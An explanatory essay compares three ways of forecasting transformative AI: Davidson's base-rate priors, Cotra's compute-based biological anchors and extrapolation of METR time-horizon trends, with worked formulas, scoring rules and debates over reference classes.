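# Forecasting transformative AI: compute models compared with base rates and trends

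## Three ways to forecast transformative AI, and how to compare them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of this kind go back at least to the 1990s, when Ray Kurzweil and others asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap. Their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra recalled in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Current forecasts range from the late 2020s to after 2100.

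Much of that spread comes from differences in method. Some forecasters count how often comparable things have happened before. Some measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate the trend. Others split the question into parts, such as how much computing power transformative AI needs and when anyone could afford it, then estimate each part and combine the estimates.

### What the forecasts are about

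The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He knew this definition was loose, so he added examples that would probably qualify. One is AI that could do the work of most of the world's full-time jobs at roughly human cost. Another is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then transforms the world.

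Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser attributes this to the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually denotes a much milder change. On the six long-run measures of human welfare and power that he charted, the original industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death and both world wars. Cotra defined the change as the world economy doubling every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 now. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four other definitions, all somewhat ambiguous because it is hard to say how large a change in wealth or power counts as radical.

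Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, another Open Philanthropy report, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its abilities rather than its economic effects, as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI would very likely be transformative, but on these definitions transformative AI could come first. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to count as transformative while remaining useless at many ordinary jobs.

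Several recent forecasts concern neither. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. It also predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Such systems might lead quickly to transformative AI, but a predicted date for either system is not a predicted date for transformative AI.

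### The three methods

A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. Karnofsky's 2016 essay has the information needed for a very simple one, based on two transitions as large as the one transformative AI would bring, to farming and to industry, in about 10,000 years. That is one per 5,000 years, or a 0.2% chance per decade, and calculating it requires no knowledge of AI.

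The weak point of base-rate forecasts is the choice of past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Davidson considered several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and treated the decades since AI research began in 1956 as a series of failed attempts. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, far above what the two-revolutions calculation implies.

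Forecasting by extending a trend requires a measure of progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* that progress is becoming harder to measure. If, for example, the horizon stood at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, six doublings would bring it to 1,728 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028. That date depends heavily on the growth rate. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and at that pace the horizon would not reach 1,728 hours until spring 2030.

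The trend line alone does not forecast transformative AI, because someone still has to decide which point on it counts. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses an earlier stretch of the same trend to estimate a median of about three years to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also use the trend in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they write that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

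Decomposition means estimating a quantity by estimating its parts and recombining them, usually by multiplication. The best-known example is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which uses quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to guess how much computing power transformative AI would need.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a system. The totals are so large that forecasters talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra's central estimates for a system about as large as a brain range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, a span of seven orders of magnitude, depending on the length of the tasks it must learn from. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute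 by the gain in efficiency. A run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the base year counts as 10^27.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary from about 2021 of Cotra's report, Karnofsky estimated that training a system somewhat larger than a brain on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion dollars (10^18). He thought AI companies might one day be able to spend a trillion dollars (10^12) or more, and a trillion is six orders of magnitude below the estimated cost. If, for illustration, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together cut the cost tenfold every five years, it would reach a trillion dollars in thirty years, around 2051. If they cut it tenfold every two years, it would get there around 2033.

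### How much each method assumes

These methods differ in how much the forecaster claims to know about how AI works. Davidson uses a thought experiment to describe the case where the forecaster claims to know least. Someone goes into isolation in 1956 and hears once a year only how much time, labour and compute has gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what it would be reasonable for that person to believe in 2021.

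Extending a trend requires the further assumptions that the measured quantity is the one that matters and that it will keep growing as it has. A compute model requires still more assumptions. Karnofsky says the main one is that computing power is the bottleneck, so transformative AI would probably follow once somebody could pay for the training. He thinks the number of assumptions and uncertain estimates makes the method less reliable, though he still calls it the best available. More assumptions also make more evidence relevant, so a new measurement of chip prices changes Cotra's compute-based forecast but not the two-revolutions calculation.

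Many writers call the bottom of the scale the "outside view" and the top the "inside view". Strictly, the outside view means forecasting from a reference class while ignoring the details of the case. *Taboo “Outside View”*, an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists looser uses, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and suspicion of weird conclusions. Cotra's model appears on both his list of things called the outside view and his list of things called the inside view. He recommends naming the technique instead of using either label, which seems right, since a hunch is no more credible for sharing a label with a well-built reference class.

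Some forecasts combine methods, which makes the labels even less useful. A base rate needs a way to count the chances for an event to happen, and it need not count them by calendar time. In one version of his calculation, Davidson counted every 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system as a new attempt at AGI. Compute was growing fast, so this put many attempts in the years before 2036. Compared with counting by calendar time, it raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. This is still a base rate, but it assumes that compute drives progress. The August 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues models effective compute, as Cotra did, but sets the amount required from measured trends, including time horizons.

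| Forecast | What it dates | Method | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | Decomposition | Median 2052 |
| Davidson | AGI | Base rate, with three clocks | 8% by 2036 |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | AGI | Extended trend | Median about three years away |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Hybrid | Likely in 2027 |

### What a better forecast would be

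Each of these forecasters gives a probability distribution over the possible years rather than a single date, with some probability left for "never". The median, the figure people quote, is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Forecasts with very different medians can still give similar probabilities for earlier years. A review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts Cotra's median at 2052 and Davidson's somewhere after 2100, but it puts the probability by 2030 at 8% in Cotra's model and 6% in Davidson's. By 2050 the figures are 47% and 11%.

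One forecast can be better than another because its median is nearer the true date or because it gave more probability to what happened, and these two measures can conflict. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2045 and gives a 1% chance of arrival by 2030, while another has a median of 2060 and gives a 10% chance. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the first forecaster's median is closer by fifteen years. But the second gave ten times the probability to arrival by then, so her forecast would have been more useful to anyone who had to prepare for an early arrival.

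The log score is the usual measure of how much probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it is the logarithm of that probability. Probabilities are at most 1, so the score is zero or negative, and higher is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 15% probability to AGI by 2036, as Davidson did with the compute clock, and another gives 8%, as he did overall.

If AGI arrives by 2036, the scores (in natural logarithms) are −1.90 and −2.53, and the 15% forecaster wins by 0.63. If it does not, the forecasters gave that outcome 85% and 92%, so the scores are −0.16 and −0.08, and the 8% forecaster wins by 0.08. The second gap is smaller by design. Both forecasters thought non-arrival likely, so it is weak evidence about which of them was right, whereas an arrival would surprise the 8% forecaster much more than the other. On average, the 15% forecaster scores higher if the true chance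 is above about 11%, and lower if it is below. Under this rule, forecasters cannot raise their expected score by reporting a probability they do not believe. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

A forecast should also give early warning. In 2016, Karnofsky needed to know whether the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%, rather than a median date, because a 10% chance was enough to make AI risk a priority for his organisation's grants. A forecast that changes only when transformative AI is nearly visible can score well and still be useless to someone in his position.

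Forecasters revise their forecasts, which is the right response to new evidence. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. In November, Davidson (2026) made a strong update towards shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report*, writing that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. A fair comparison therefore has to use forecasts from the same date, since forecasters in 2026 had six more years of news to work with than those in 2020.

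### Why nobody can score the main question yet

These forecasts are hard to score partly because transformative AI has not arrived and most of the deadlines are still ahead. Even if 2030 passes without it, Davidson's 6% will beat Cotra's 8% by only about 0.02 on the log score, a negligible difference.

Even after transformative AI arrived, people would dispute how accurate the forecasts had been. Muehlhauser notes that Open Philanthropy's forecast required only that AI had more or less locked in its full impact by the deadline, not that the impact had already shown up. Reasonable judges could disagree by years about when that happened. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies do slow down, a late arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong. Transformative AI will also arrive for the first time only once,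 so even a clear result could be partly due to luck.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises the AI company Anthropic's forecast on similar grounds. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for sharper definitions and for intermediate predictions that people could check beforehand. Until the outcome is known, there are three other ways to judge forecasts, and each tests something slightly different.

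Breaking a forecast into explicit inputs makes it easier to check them. Cotra gave figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and events have since tested all three. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that spending and the price of compute were close to her projections, but that algorithms improved by 200% a year, against a forecast of 30%. The amount of compute that transformative AI requires, the most uncertain input from the start, can't be checked this way. Accurate inputs also wouldn't show that the model's structure is right. Forecasters in a tournament called the XPT predicted some of the same inputs, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that their own timelines for transformative AI were longer than the ones Cotra's model produced from their numbers, presumably because they doubted the model.

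Forecasts from any method can be checked against interim milestones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's scenario, *AI 2027*, with events through the end of 2025. Progress on the measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. But milestones may be poor guides to transformative AI, because a forecaster can be right about benchmark scores and revenue for years and still be wrong about what it takes to transform an economy.

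The last substitute is to apply the same methods to other technologies whose outcomes are already known. Davidson did a little of this when he asked whether his reasoning would give absurd probabilities in other contexts. Past technologies provide many resolved cases, which AI lacks. How far their lessons apply to AI is debatable, because few of them did much of the work of improving themselves, as AI has begun to do.

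## Making a forecast from base rates

A base rate is usually the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. For AGI this gives zero, because researchers have been trying to build it since 1956 and have not yet succeeded. Zero can't be right, since the same calculation would have ruled out every invention before it was made. Davidson's 2021 report explains how to get a sensible probability from a record with no successes. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior". A prior is the probability someone starts from before considering further evidence.

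### Laplace's rule

The method starts from a question posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, how confident should they be that it will rise tomorrow? Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, even after three days. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has some fixed chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next one. An easier way to get the same answer is to add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then divide sunrises by days. Davidson calls these imaginary days virtual observations.

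The years 1957 to 2020 count as 64 failures to develop AGI. Adding one virtual success and one virtual failure gives one success in 66 observations, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. The yearly chance falls a little with each further failure, and over the 16 years to the end of 2036 the total chance of AGI is about 20%.

Laplace's rule gives ridiculous answers for the early years. In 1956 there were only the two virtual observations, so the rule gives the founders of the field a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The same mistake affects the forecast for 2036, because the rule treats the 64 failures as the only reason to put the chance of AGI next year below 50%, even though anyone could have guessed before the first failure that AGI would be hard to build.

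Another problem is that the forecast depends on the length of a trial, even when nothing about AI changes. With one-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade is 91%. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

### The formula

Davidson kept Laplace's structure but replaced its hidden assumptions with four choices. The forecaster chooses a start date, what counts as a trial, a first-trial probability p, and the number v of virtual successes to add to the record. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The larger v is, the more slowly failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/p + n/v).

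With one virtual success, which is Davidson's usual choice, this becomes 1/(1/p + n), and the chance that the next trial fails is (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n). To find the chance that all of the next m trials fail, multiply m fractions of this kind, each with n one higher than the last. Every numerator after the first cancels with the denominator before it, which leaves (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one success:

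P = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

At the end of 2020, n is 64 and m is 16. Laplace's p of 1/2 gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%, while Davidson's central value of 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The formula also implies that if p is 1/300, the chance of success within the first 299 trials is 50%.

| First-trial probability | Even odds after | By 2036, seen from end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from end of 2026 |
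|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The last column moves the forecast forward six years, so n is 70 and m is 10. For a fixed deadline, n + m is constant, so the denominator stays at 379 and each year without AGI reduces the numerator by one. The update to 2.6% reflects only the passing of six years without AGI, and it would be the same if AI research had stopped in 2020.

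The table also shows that, contrary to what people sometimes argue, researchers' long record of failure is only a weak reason to think AGI is far off. If p is 1/300, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone whose forecast for 2036 is around 1% must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries, and the failures since then have added little to that opinion.

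### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson took p from four reference classes. He considers the most informative to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he conservatively gave such a field a 25% chance of reaching its goal in the first 100 years. Setting n = 0 and m = 100 in the formula and solving for p gives about 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, a 50% chance in the first 50 years, gives 1/50.

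There is much better data on notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved one has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. But Davidson calls this the least informative of his four classes, because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. The other two classes set upper limits on p. If fields are now trying to build about ten transformative technologies, a p much above 1/100 would mean that an implausible number of them succeed within a decade. The history of technologies that transformed work and society suggests a p below 1/130. From this evidence, he settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and said that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

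The last of these classes shows how much the estimate depends on how years are weighted. Davidson assumed that two transformative developments had happened in human history, the same number used to work out the chance of one in 5,000 per year from Karnofsky's essay. But he let the chance of such a development vary with the amount of technological progress in each year, and recent years contain far more progress than ancient ones. His result was one in 130 per year, nearly forty times higher.

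Anyone who wants to reproduce these forecasts should take p from Davidson's own report. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful illustrated summary, gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, or 1/25. With that value, the formula gives about 15% by 2036, which doesn't match any of his calendar-year results. It would also mean that the field's founders should have given even odds of AGI by 1980. The 4% is probably the forecast for 2036 copied into the wrong place.

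The start date and the number of virtual successes matter much less when p is small. With p at 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 1945, the year of the first digital computer, changes the forecast from 4.2% to 4.1%. Moving the start to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may use, raises the forecast to 4.8%.

A sceptic could start counting trials in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then. The forecast is then 0.22% if every year counts equally, which assumes that AGI was as likely to arrive in a Bronze Age year as in 2020. When Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 trials, and the forecast was about 3%.

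To choose the number of virtual successes, he asked what a reasonable person would conclude from failure. Suppose p is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, a huge drop given that 50 years of failure was never very surprising. With ten, it falls only to 1/105. He preferred values between a half and one. At p = 1/300, choosing a half instead of one lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

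### Changing the clock

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a growing field, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. So besides counting each 1% rise in compute as a trial, Davidson tried counting each 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of effort AGI needs, which suggests that each doubling should count about equally.

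The researcher version needs its own p, which Davidson derived from the old one. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and he set p so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as before. AI was growing faster, by about 11% a year if the number of published papers is a fair guide, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a field growing at 4.3%. In the formula, the 64 years of failure become about 159, and the 16 years ahead become about 40. The forecast is then 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, double the calendar-year forecast.

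The compute version also needs a way to convert growth in research into growth in compute. Davidson based the conversion on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over that period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute.

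For the history of compute, he assumed that the first AI system used what one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, so the largest training run had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude. For the years to 2036, he assumed that prices would fall by another two orders of magnitude and that spending on the largest run would reach either $100 million or $100 billion. Converted to ordinary years of research, the growth so far counts as about 190 years of failure, and the growth to 2036 adds 37 or 69 more years. The formula then gives about 7% and 12%, close to the 7% and 13% that Davidson reports.

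Davidson's central estimate for compute is higher still, at 15%, mostly because of the start date. AGI may have been out of reach until developers could afford roughly as much compute as a brain uses. In that case, the failures before then are almost no evidence about later attempts, so they no longer lower the forecast. He gave this late start half the weight.

| What counts as one trial | Low | Central | High |
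|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest compute used | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

*Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020.*

Davidson chose 2036 partly so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, which put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%. Whether Davidson's forecast passes 10% depends on whether it measures time in calendar years or in training compute. No value of p in his preferred range reaches 10% with calendar years, but the central estimate with compute is well above it. However, if companies multiply their training compute a thousandfold in a few years and AGI does not appear, a forecaster using compute has to count many more failures than one using calendar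 years, which lowers the forecast more.

Davidson combined the three clocks by giving each a starting weight of 30% and putting the last 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had strongly expected AGI before 2020, in proportion to how wrong it had been. Because of this step, a more optimistic starting assumption can produce a slightly lower forecast. Suppose someone puts 20% on AGI being impossible and the rest on a calendar-year forecast. If that forecast has a p of 1/100, the 64 years without AGI raise the weight on impossibility to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. If it has a p of 1/10, the weight rises to 67% and the chance is 5.9%, because 64 years without AGI are much more likely if AGI is impossible than if it is easy.

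### Forecasts from the history of economic growth

Other forecasters look for base rates in the history of the economy rather than of research. This suits transformative AI, which is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of growth phases, in which industry replaced farming and something faster, possibly AI, may replace industry. David Roodman's 2020 model is one of a group of models that, as Davidson describes them, fit a curve to data on gross world product over a very long period. Many such models predict that growth will speed up significantly this century.

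An example with made-up numbers shows why they predict this. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the next four would take 25, 12.5, 6.3 and 3.1 years, about 47 years in all. The fifth would take less than two years, which is faster than the doubling every two and a half years that Cotra used to define transformative AI. If the doubling time stayed at 25 years, the economy would never grow that fast.

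The forecast depends almost entirely on whether growth is accelerating, and the answer changes with the period. Growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years, so extrapolating from the long record gives explosive growth. But Davidson points out that income per person in the United States has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that any acceleration is coming. Extrapolating from this recent record gives continued steady growth, and forecasters can't determine from the growth data alone which period to use.

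Hanson's approach also has too few cases. Two transitions have only one gap between them, which is very little evidence for the timing of a third. These models are useful for answering critics who sometimes dismiss transformative AI on the ground that growth has never changed so drastically, because the long record shows that it has. They are much less useful for predicting dates, and because they contain no information about AI, they can't show whether AI would cause the next acceleration.

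### Which past cases count

Several of the numbers above changed a lot when someone picked a different set of past cases. Philosophers and forecasters call this the reference class problem, and in 2005 people on a futurist mailing list were already arguing about how it applied to AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that there "is no outside view of when AI will arrive". He thought the outside view works when a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing, such as writing a school curriculum. When no class is obvious, forecasters tend to choose one that gives the answer they already had in mind. He asked, sarcastically, why nobody used the class of predictions made by people whose names end in N.

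Hanson (2005), replying to *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that this standard was far too strict. Even for a supposedly unprecedented event, someone could collect past predictions of unprecedented events and count how many came true, and when. He also quoted the paper that started the argument, which warns that people nearly always think their own problem is unique, even when useful statistics are available. Even a crude outside view with many faults can be more accurate than the intuition it replaces.

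Sixteen years later, Kokotajlo took a position closer to Yudkowsky's. His essay *Taboo “Outside View”* argues that the outside view would work much better if AGI had taken off many times before. He therefore rejects the claim, which opens the essay, that forecasters must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen AGI take off. His main complaint about looser uses of the phrase is that they gain undeserved credibility from studies that tested only reference classes. He wants to reserve the term "reference class" for cases where the sample is fairly large and the resemblance is close.

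The best reply to him is that people do misuse the phrase "outside view", but that this isn't a good reason to drop it. One critical reviewer of the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site, pointed out that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too. Another reader thought the phrase marks a real difference between looking for patterns in past events and reasoning about mechanisms. That reader still uses it, but agreed that applying it to Hanson's growth phases made the argument for them sound stronger than it was.

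By Kokotajlo's stricter standard, Davidson's classes are mostly analogies. Eleven successful technologies are a small sample, and the conjectures have good data but resemble AGI least. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time technologies took to go from first idea to realisation, as flight did between the ancient Greeks and the Wright brothers. Davidson didn't work out what p these classes would imply, but it is hard to believe the values would all be near 1/300.

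Still, he did what Yudkowsky's objection calls for by using several classes, saying how little he trusted each one, and publishing the range of answers. Values of p from 1/1000 to 1/100 give forecasts from 1.5% to 8.9%, a wide range that still rules out near-certainty and near-impossibility. Hanson's defence helps less here than it seems to, because he was comparing crude statistics with unaided intuition. The serious alternatives for AI now include measured trends and explicit models, which can also be wrong but are not mere hunches.

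### What the method leaves out

Davidson lists strengths of his framework as well as weaknesses. It quantifies how much past failure should count, makes clear which assumptions drive the result, and suits someone who is deeply unsure how hard AGI is. It does not require an estimate of what fraction of the way to AGI researchers have come. It also leaves much of the probability for the distant future. With calendar years as trials and a p of 1/300, a forecast made at the end of 2020 does not reach a 50% chance of AGI until 2383.

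The framework assumes the same chance of success in every trial. This is plainly false, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but correcting it has only a small effect on the forecast. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the chance of success starts near zero and rises later. He held the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, and the forecast for AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The change is modest because this version, like the original, uses no information about how many achievements remain. If a forecaster knew that three were still missing after 64 years and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 would be under 1%.

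Davidson chose p in 2021, but the method is meant to represent what someone could reasonably have believed in 1956. Nobody can fully set aside the knowledge that the next 64 years passed without AGI. If that knowledge lowered his p, the forecast counts those years of failure twice and is too low.

The framework's most serious weakness is that it deliberately leaves out relevant evidence. Davidson wrote in 2021 that its near-term probabilities were too high, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI and the formula took no account of that. As a simple fix, he suggested assuming that AGI would not arrive before some later year. If that year was 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. By late 2026, the omitted evidence suggested that the probabilities were too low. METR had measured rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and Davidson had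 moved strongly towards shorter timelines. The formula's probabilities had nevertheless fallen, because the only new evidence it included was six more failures to develop AGI.

A forecaster can still start from a base rate and update it using Bayes' rule. A forecast of 2.6% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 37, so reaching even odds requires evidence about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's compute-based 15% in 2021, evidence about six times as likely would have been enough. Rapid progress on long tasks is surely more likely if AGI is ten years away than if it is a century away, but estimating how much more likely requires a view about what measurements of that progress mean.

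Davidson also proposed a test that would be more informative about the method than any of these adjustments. He wanted to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, apply the formula to each, and see whether its probabilities matched what happened. His 2021 report lists this test as future work, so he had not yet checked the method behind his 8% against any technology whose date is known.

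## Extending a measured trend in AI capability

Trend extrapolation starts from the evidence that Davidson's formula leaves out, the measured improvement in AI systems. The forecaster picks a measure of capability, fits a growth rate to past readings, decides what level counts as arrival, and works out when the trend will get there. If the measure doubles at regular intervals, the calculation is:

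months until arrival = doubling time × log₂(level needed / level now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, so the forecast is fairly insensitive to errors in capability levels. If the true level today is half the measured one, arrival is delayed by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally.

### Picking the measure

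The best-known measure is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI system attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

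The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a system has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. The people whose times were used were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire two hours.

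Other task sets give very different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 38 hours, using a language model's predictions of how long the tasks take humans. METR's estimate for the same model was about 12 hours. The growth rates are much closer, with the WeirdML horizon doubling every 4.8 months.

The gap is far larger when the tasks come from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates a real-work horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's data for equally capable models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay arrival by a year and a half if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.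 Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Slower growth would make the delay longer.

He notes that his comparison has its own problem because some real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the short tasks that employees hand over were impossible, the 80% horizon would stay very short however good the AI became. Still, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results. Most jobs are not like that, so the trend is much better evidence about coding than about the whole economy.

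### Fitting the growth rate

In March 2025, METR estimated that the best system had a time horizon of about one hour and that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend by 20 months gives about seven hours for November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours. Reaching 27 hours in those 20 months would take 4.75 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months.

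This comparison combines measurements from different task sets, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The seven-month trend could have held throughout only if the new tasks overstate the horizon 3.7-fold compared with the old ones, which would be a large error but not an absurd one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the new tasks alone overstated the horizon by that much, the true figure would be nearer 12 hours and the doubling time 5.6 months. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

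METR had tried to separate the two effects in January 2026, when it replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and re-measured 14 models (METR, 2026). GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. These changes made progress look faster.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
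|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*METR's estimates from January 2026. The 2019 fit for the new tasks reuses old readings for the earliest models.*

The choice of period affects the forecast more than the choice of tasks does. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. From there, the three rates in the right-hand column give about 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later.

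Fitting the trend to a long period averages out unusually strong and weak releases, but it includes years when companies trained AI differently. A shorter period describes current conditions better, but the estimate rests on few models and changes quickly. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, METR's fit from 2024 onwards gave 89 days.

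Fitting only the recent data therefore requires a reason to think the change will last. The usual explanation for the speed-up is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post with the three-year median for AGI, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

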